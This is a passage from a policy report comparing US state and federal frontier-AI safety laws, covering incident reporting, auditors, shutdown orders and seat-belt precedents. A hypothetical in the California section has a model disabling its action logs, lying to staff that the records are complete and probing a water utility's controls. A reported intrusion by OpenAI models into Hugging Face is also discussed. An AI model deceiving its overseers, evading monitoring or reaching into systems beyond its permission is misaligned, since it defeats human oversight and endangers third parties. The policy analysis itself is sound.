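| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the state laws cover fewer models.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. It is unclear whether either fine would deter companies. Amendments made shortly before the final votes cut California's cap from $10 million to $1 million, according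 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The fines in both states also apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and would then have to report incidents, but neither statute sets a fine if it fails to do so, which makes its duty barely enforceable.

### A dangerous incident in California

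Suppose a large developer in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to write code. On 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has been switching off the software that records its actions and then telling staff the records are complete. While the software was off, the model was probing a water company's control systems.

The developer first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds, and three of them require actual harm:

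- a death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a death or injury that results from losing control of a model;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

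The water company case probably belongs to the fourth kind. But the developer's lawyers could dispute what "materially increased" means, and if they conclude that the incident doesn't qualify, people outside the company may never hear about it.

If the incident qualifies, the developer has until 16 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Under New York's rule it would have until 4 March. If people were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office can be brief, giving the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

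The Office must review the report and may then pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may learn of the incident only from an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer that reported late, made misleading statements about the danger or broke its own safety framework. But a developer that reported on time and followed its framework has met the law's requirements and can keep using the model. The law doesn't empower any state official to examine the model, repeat the developer's tests or order the model switched off.

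Officials may be unable to reconstruct what happened. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three state laws require reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the logs that would show what the model did to the water company.

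California can require a developer to submit a report, but it has no testers of its own to examine the model. It could forward the report to the federal testing centre, which has specialists in the kind of problem reported, but the centre would need the developer's consent to examine the model.

### The intrusion that didn't count

The most similar real incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, never reached the Office's review. The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That seems right, since there are no known deaths or injuries and no reports of damage near $1 billion. The fourth category is more arguable. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, but this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it isn't clear that they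 deceived OpenAI.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one. The late amendments to SB 53 are also part of the problem, because they restricted some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. A high threshold has some merit, since reports of models behaving oddly could overwhelm an emergency office with few AI specialists. But near misses are the least harmful way to learn about a danger, and requiring more of these reports would do little damage to companies' reputations because they go to officials in confidence.

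A shorter deadline does not fix this, because New York uses the same four categories as California, and Illinois's law closely follows both. The 72-hour rule would probably not have led to a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, or of an event like the Medicare breach in Australia, which hurt nobody. To do better, Australia would need both a fast deadline and a much broader definition of an incident.

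New York may be able to fix the problem without another law, because its new office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. California's officials have less freedom. The legislature removed a rulemaking power for the Attorney General from the final bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly advice on updating the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. That request doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

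### Companies write the rules they must follow

SB 53 lists the topics a company's safety framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about a dangerous model, how it protects the weights and how it manages models used only in-house. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The company writes its own policy on each one and is then legally bound by it.

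This still improves on the promises developers made in Seoul, because a company that ignores its framework now risks a lawsuit and not just embarrassment. It also cannot legally make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge on training in February 2026, and nothing in the law forbids such a change. The law may even discourage precise promises, because a promise to run a specific test by a specific date gives the Attorney General something to sue over, while a promise of "appropriate" testing does not. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each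 topic.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

An official reading these documents has little to check them against. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, insider tips and suspicion. There is no sign that the Attorney General had brought a case under SB 53 by late November 2026. This may be because the law had been in force for only eleven months or because every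 company had complied, but the state may also have missed violations because it cannot look inside the companies.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower disclosures. These reports should provide the first official figures. If the Office has received no incident reports, that will be hard to interpret, because an incident must meet a high threshold to count.

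### Insiders and hired auditors

Since California has no testers, employees are its best source of information about what happens inside developers. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The protection against retaliation is strong, but only covered employees have it. If one sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

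Few workers qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the September 2025 amendments removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that such late changes weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong a word in the case of a safety researcher who would be fully protected.

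But an engineer who builds products and happens to find the model's false records would not be covered. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill, California's general law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The engineer could therefore safely report a cover-up, but not necessarily a danger that the company was legally free to ignore.

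Illinois also requires every large developer to hire an independent private auditor each year, starting in 2028, to check its compliance. As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required the auditor to have expertise in frontier model safety, barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibited payment that depended on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

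The Act's audits are stronger than those in the White House pact of September 2026 because rivals could read the findings, which companies can apparently keep private under the pact. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily, and the auditor does not have to test any models. The company also chooses its own auditor, as it apparently can under the pact.

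California has been more cautious about auditing. Moses describes two recent laws, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved auditors that companies can choose to use. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence on liability. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

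### Trust without much verification

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a way of producing evidence. The study argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate AI early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims.

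That is a fair account of the law's logic, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. The study more or less concedes this by recommending that the state strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It also treats some basic questions as unsettled, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

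The list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which needs people who understand these reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This support is somewhat surprising, since AEI is a think tank that generally favours free markets. The two institutions agree on disclosure as a first step, but the pace of change does not justify leaving out a right of access.

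The usual objections to leaving this to the states are cost and conflicting duties. Levi and colleagues call the result an emerging patchwork, and each new law does add paperwork. In New York, a large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it operates a frontier model, and must also pay a share of the new office's costs. Illinois will add the cost of an audit. But it is hard to find a case where obeying one of these laws would mean breaking another. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so the three state laws could become almost a national rule unless Congress overrides them.

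All three laws also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. In California, these standards can include guidance documents. If the federal testing centre wrote strict enough guidance on reporting incidents, the state's Office of Emergency Services could designate it. The guidance, though voluntary at the federal level, would then be legally binding in California for developers that chose to report incidents under it.

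### Newsom's second attempt

In September 2026, nine days after Pho's article appeared, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new audit laws and to make recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. On 18 November he proposed giving the state emergency authority to shut down AI, setting baseline safety standards, requiring outside oversight and capping recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Much of this resembles the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

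New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and a bill needs a two-thirds vote to start sooner. The state would also need people who could use any new powers. In the water company case, an official with authority to shut down the model would have to decide based on a short statement from its developer, which could arrive up to 15 days after the developer found the problem. To get independent evidence, California would have to hire or borrow testers and give them a right to examine the model. A levy on large developers, like New York's, is one way to fund this, since a company cannot withdraw the money when it dislikes a finding.

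## Bills in the US Congress: who would test and who could stop a release

California can require frontier developers to report dangerous incidents, but it cannot examine their models. Several proposals in Congress would go further, though they differ on who should examine models and who should be able to stop a release. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, which would make the largest developers hire licensed private inspectors and let the commerce secretary suspend a model. None has become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

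### The rival proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte published in June. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption of state law.

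The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. They narrowed the preemption, sharpened the rules on auditing, and won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. They introduced the new bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan published *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven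 had reached the House floor.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill is therefore a guide to the design, but its details may change.

Other proposals would give the main jobs to different bodies. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an AI Safety Board. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act.

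Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework without legislative text on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. This goes much further than a bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year, which told NIST's testing centre to develop *voluntary* testing standards.

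Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's bill.

The table sets the July bill beside proposals that make a different choice.

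| Choice | FRONTIER Act | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the evaluator? | The developer does both | Hawley–Blumenthal: the Department of Energy runs the tests |
| Is access guaranteed? | Yes, to the private evaluator | Hawley–Blumenthal: yes, to the government |
| Do evaluators need a licence? | Those who judge whether safeguards are adequate do | Anthropic's draft: no |
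| Who can stop a release? | The commerce secretary | Anthropic's draft: a court, if the government asks |
| What must the government prove first? | An imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days | Anthropic's draft: the same kind of risk, but to a court before any block |
| Does stronger state law survive? | Not on transparency, audits or incident reports | June draft: no state rules on model development for three years |

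### Auditors and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has both earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the one in the state laws, so the Act would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, but one with almost no sales would still be exempt from the main duties.

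Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California. But a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak policy. Each large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework.

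Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), very large developers would need a second kind of inspector, an independent verification organisation licensed by the under secretary. The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A private firm would make that judgment first, whereas in Britain the Commons business committee wanted the government to make it.

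The verifier would have a right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models the developer uses only in-house. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get the findings softened before the government saw them. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

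As written, the FRONTIER Act would put legal force behind testing by private firms and give government testers much less power. They could read the verifier's report and the evidence behind it, but the bill doesn't let them test a model themselves. It also gives no role to the existing testing centre, the country's AI safety institute, which would still depend on its voluntary agreements. Cantwell's framework would do more for the institute, because NIST would write the binding standards and the government would do some of the testing itself.

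The bill is less strict about corrections than about access. A verifier can recommend changes, and the developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier gives the under secretary an opinion on whether that response is adequate. A developer that doesn't respond as required faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for responding on time and declining to make the change. The under secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

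### The trouble with choosing your own examiner

The bill has several rules to stop inspectors from favouring developers. The annual auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and can lose the licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards.

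None of this stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract ends. Even with a ban on paying for a good result, a verifier could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, especially with so few potential clients. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the bill, says it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

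To illustrate the temptation with invented numbers, suppose a verifier has three clients, each paying $10 million a year. If it writes a strict report on one of them, there is an even chance that the client leaves the next year, so strictness costs $5 million on average. A soft report keeps the client, but if it is exposed, the verifier loses its licence and all three fees, worth $30 million. The verifier therefore earns more on average from the soft report as long as the chance of exposure is below one in six. When the risk is a rare catastrophe that may never happen, a verifier could easily believe the chance of exposure is lower than that.

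The threat of lawsuits also helps keep auditors in other fields honest. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that threat for licensed verifiers. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but these limits leave a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

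Congress could change the incentive by letting the under secretary assign verifiers, preferably at random. The developer would still pay, but at a fixed rate and to a firm it had not picked. In the example, the verifier would then lose no income by writing a strict report, so even a small risk of exposure would make honesty the better choice. Congress could go further and have all the very large developers pay into one fund, which would pay the verifiers, so that no verifier depended on any one company's account. The bill already does this on a small scale by requiring large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of a public register.

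Researchers have tested this kind of reform on pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

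This is strong evidence that who picks and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. I expect the rechecks to be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney twice and compare the numbers, but two competent verifiers could study the same safety framework and disagree in good faith about whether it is adequate, which makes a lenient opinion much harder to expose. That seems to me a reason to rely less on the threat of exposure and more on assigning verifiers to companies.

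### A failed biosecurity test a week before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model on 8 March. On 1 March, its verifier finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, giving help that isn't available from public sources.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must first decide how serious the problem is. If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who would hear by 4 March. If it concludes only that the safeguards are no longer adequate, it has seven days to file a report, which could arrive on launch day, and the developer then gets another week to reply. This second route is too slow to stop the launch, but a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to prefer it.

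The developer's lawyers would probably argue that nothing is imminent because an attacker would need months to use the model's advice, but the bill's wording favours the government. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm on the scale set in California's law, and treats that risk as imminent if it is "present or impending". A risk that exists now can therefore qualify even if the attack would come months later.

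The secretary can act on a preliminary determination, after consulting the under secretary. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 7 March:

- The order takes effect at once. It can stop the whole launch or only part of it, for example by allowing a release with the biology answers blocked.
- The developer has until 17 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
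- The order lapses by 21 April at the latest, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

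All this assumes that the verifier had examined the model, but the bill doesn't require it to examine each new model before launch. If the company's own staff had run the test, the bill wouldn't require them to tell the verifier that day. The developer would have to publish its risk assessment results by launch, but it could redact details for security reasons, and the model would be on sale by then.

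The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would close this gap by requiring developers to submit a model to the Department of Energy before selling it. Government testers would check for biological dangers every time, whatever the company's staff chose to mention. They may also be better at it, since a Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing a model's ability to design biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. The aide said outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. But requiring a test does not in itself require the model to pass, so the law also has to specify what happens if the model fails. The FRONTIER Act is much clearer about that.

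Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a court that the risk was imminent before it could block the launch. If the referral came on 4 March, the government would have four days left to do so. Courts can issue emergency orders that quickly, but the government's lawyers would have to explain a classified biological danger to a judge with no training in the subject, against a company that knows the model far better than they do.

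### Whether stronger state laws survive

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

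The federal duties would mostly be stronger than the ones they replaced. California's law would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody was hurt. The federal bill would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was injured. Penalties for late reports would grow by up to $1 million a day, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue under the federal law.

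The timing is a worse problem, because the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law. The under secretary would then have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For some months, companies might not have to report incidents to anyone. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

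Preemption would also limit what states could do later. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, while the July bill's narrower block has no end date. If the federal office turned out to be weak, California could not respond by requiring its own audits. The state might still be able to adopt Governor Newsom's proposed emergency power to shut down AI, since shutdowns are not among the three areas. But the bill's list of exceptions doesn't mention shutdowns, so the courts would probably have to decide.

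Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report a dangerous incident in confidence, but it doesn't protect an employee from retaliation if their boss finds out. California's whistleblower protections look likely to survive, because retaliation isn't one of the three areas the bill preempts either.

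OpenAI would accept federal rules in place of state ones. Its June blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law, preempt the states and strengthen the federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

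### Delay, politics and a shortage of verifiers

Developers' most obvious complaint is delay. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a backlog at the Department of Energy could hold up a harmless model. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because it requires no approval before release and delays only the models that the secretary decides to stop.

A more serious worry is that the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, could use a provisional order to punish a company that had annoyed the White House. Six weeks off the market would hurt any developer, even if the order then lapsed. The secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days, but would not have to publish provisional ones. The secretary could equally protect a favoured company by ignoring a verifier's warning, because the bill says only that the secretary "may" issue an order.

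Political interference is also possible under current law. In June the administration used export controls to get Anthropic to take two models offline, and in September it asked two developers to withhold models from Britain. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They would have to give reasons, and a court could eventually review them. Officials might get around this by citing a different danger to national security. A rule requiring officials to go to court first, like Anthropic's, would protect companies better but would be slower. A board could also help if its members had fixed terms and the president could not easily dismiss them.

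Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for checking frontier developers exists yet, so the government should do the checking at first and hand it over to approved private firms later, if at all. The FRONTIER Act depends on such a market appearing. Its verification duty begins only a year after the under secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take a client, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never starts. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards and authorities were not ready, and this bill would build a similar delay into the law.

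The office that grants the licences may not be ready either. The bill's text supports the claim in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The under secretary appears in the list of definitions, as someone the commerce secretary shall appoint, and no section authorises a general budget or staff. The same official would have to write three sets of regulations in 180 days.

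Rules like these can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The bill mostly avoids this by reserving the expensive duties for companies that have spent billions. But the under secretary can only raise the thresholds, not lower them, which is a problem because training gets cheaper as methods improve. A company that could build a dangerous model for a tenth of today's cost might fall outside the rules, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover it.

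### What the new Congress changes

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, and Democrats will decide which ones get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where she can turn her framework into a bill. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which will also have a Democratic majority. Her November summary came about two weeks after the election, early enough for the new version to be ready when the new Congress meets.

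Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need some Republican votes to pass a law. Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI and can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

In exchange for their votes, Republicans are most likely to ask that federal law preempt state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee in 2026, told reporters that he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, and that a federal standard would have to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption for little in return. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress meets, so if the talks fail, the largest developers will still have binding duties in three states. That should put more pressure on the companies than on the Democrats to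 reach a deal.

Congress could help the existing testing centre without settling who would test AI models or who could stop a release. The centre's $10 million comes from the annual spending bills, which are much harder for a president to veto than a bill about AI alone.

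## What education adds: seat-belt campaigns and AI training duties

Every rule described so far, from New York's 72-hour deadline to the proposed federal verifiers, depends on people knowing what it requires of them. Critics in Australia complained that the national AI plan gave firms little guidance on existing law. But education is also the cheapest and least controversial thing a government can offer, which makes it a tempting substitute for a rule.

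Seat belts are the best-measured precedent. American campaigns that only told people about belts achieved little, but laws and visible policing helped raise use from about one person in seven to four in five. For AI, the EU created a legal duty to train staff but attached no fine, and weakened the duty a week before authorities could enforce it.

### Who needs to know what

Staff who build AI need to recognise a dangerous result and know whom to tell. An engineer who finds that a model has been falsifying its logs won't know to report it as a "critical safety incident" if she has never heard the term. Staff who only use AI need to know where it fails, because a rule requiring human oversight is worthless if, for example, a recruiter accepts every score the AI gives.

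Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) groups staff by what they do with AI rather than by rank. Everyone would learn that models can invent facts, and would be told where to raise a concern. Regular users would also learn how to check their system's output. People overseeing high-risk systems would learn to spot bias and malfunction and know when to step in.

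Company directors need to understand how much a test result leaves out. Under the White House pact of September 2026, outside auditors report to a committee of the board. A report of "We found no dangerous abilities" means little if the auditor had three days and never saw the model without its filters. A director who doesn't ask about those limits has no reason to delay a launch.

Officials need the most technical knowledge, because they have to decide what to do about a result. Services Australia treated OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach as an ordinary software flaw report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary might have a few days to decide whether a failed biosecurity test justifies stopping a release.

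The public needs to know much less. Customers need to know which products an institute has tested and what it found, and rejected job applicants need to know that they can complain to an authority. Voters also influence whether an institute gets any powers.

### What raised seat-belt use

By 1968, US rules required belts in the front seats of all new cars. Public-service advertisements and media campaigns then tried to persuade people to wear them, and the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) judges those early efforts "largely ineffective". In 1983, observers found only 14% of people in cars wearing a belt.

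Ignorance wasn't the main obstacle to seat-belt use. A 1985 study for carmakers found that 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives but only 41% used them, according to the Marist Poll. The 41% was probably self-reported, because MMWR, a US government health bulletin, puts actual use at 15% early that year.

New York passed the first state seat-belt law in 1984, and other states soon followed. National belt use reached 23% by the end of 1985 and 49% in 1990. From 1993, more states let police stop a car just because someone inside wasn't wearing a belt, and many ran publicised ticketing campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket". Belt use rose to 71% in 2000 and just over 80% by 2006, according to the National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007).

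A rising national figure can't show what caused the rise. *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues, 2001) pooled studies that compared belt use before and after a change, or between states with different laws. The first three rows below give the median results. The last row comes from a summary of a companion review of child safety seats by the CDC, the US public health agency.

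| Measure | Effect on observed use | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A belt law | Up 33 percentage points | 10 |
| Power to stop a car over a belt alone | 14 points higher than under a weaker law | 5 |
| Extra enforcement with publicity | Up 16 points during the campaign | 15 |
| Education alone (child seats) | Insufficient evidence to judge | Not given |

Part of the gain in seat-belt use from publicised enforcement faded after the campaigns ended. In the 11 programmes that counted again later, use had fallen by a median of 6 percentage points but was still 9 points above where it had started.

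A finding of "insufficient evidence" leaves open whether education works. The CDC found strong evidence for programmes that taught parents and supplied the seats, so teaching may work well when people also get the means to act on it. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions*, a later map of the research, found 138 studies that measured belt use, 51% of them on education and 40% on enforcement, but it doesn't show which approach worked better. *Evidence From the Decade of Action for Road Safety*, which reviewed 33 studies from 17 poorer countries, found some of its strongest support for traffic laws and enforcement.

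Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of seat-belt laws from the effect of education, because a new law makes the news and extra enforcement always came with publicity. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues listed the contribution of publicity as an open question. They thought belt laws worked by making people expect to be caught and by making belt use a norm, and both depend on people hearing about the law. Early campaigns taught drivers that belts save lives, which most of them came to believe anyway, while later campaigns told them that police were writing tickets that month.

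Enforcement also reached people whom persuasion had missed. After California strengthened its law, belt use rose by 23 percentage points overall, but by 39 points among drivers with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.10. Drunk drivers, who were among the most likely to crash, had previously been among the least likely to wear a belt.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas a developer that skips a safety test mostly endangers other people and may gain a few weeks on its rivals. If advice about their own survival didn't persuade most drivers to buckle up, similar advice about strangers' safety is unlikely to persuade a company to delay a launch. In this respect, AI needs binding rules more than road safety did.

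Anyone can fasten a seat belt, but a company may want to check its hiring software for bias and not know how. Teaching can fix that problem in a way that a fine alone can't. Training enforcers also matters far more for AI than for seat belts, because police can see a missing belt through the windscreen, while spotting a weak safety test takes access and expertise.

Frontier developers probably need the least teaching. They employ many of the people who invented the tests, and OpenAI already knows that its agents can break into computers. Governments can do more good by teaching the many firms that buy AI and the officials who supervise both developers and buyers.

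### The EU's duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. As the European Commission's *AI Literacy* explains, it originally required providers and users of AI systems to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. AI literacy means the knowledge and skill to use AI in an informed way and to understand its risks. Firms had to consider what these people already knew, what the system was for and whom it would affect. The duty covers every organisation that uses AI at work, including a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot.

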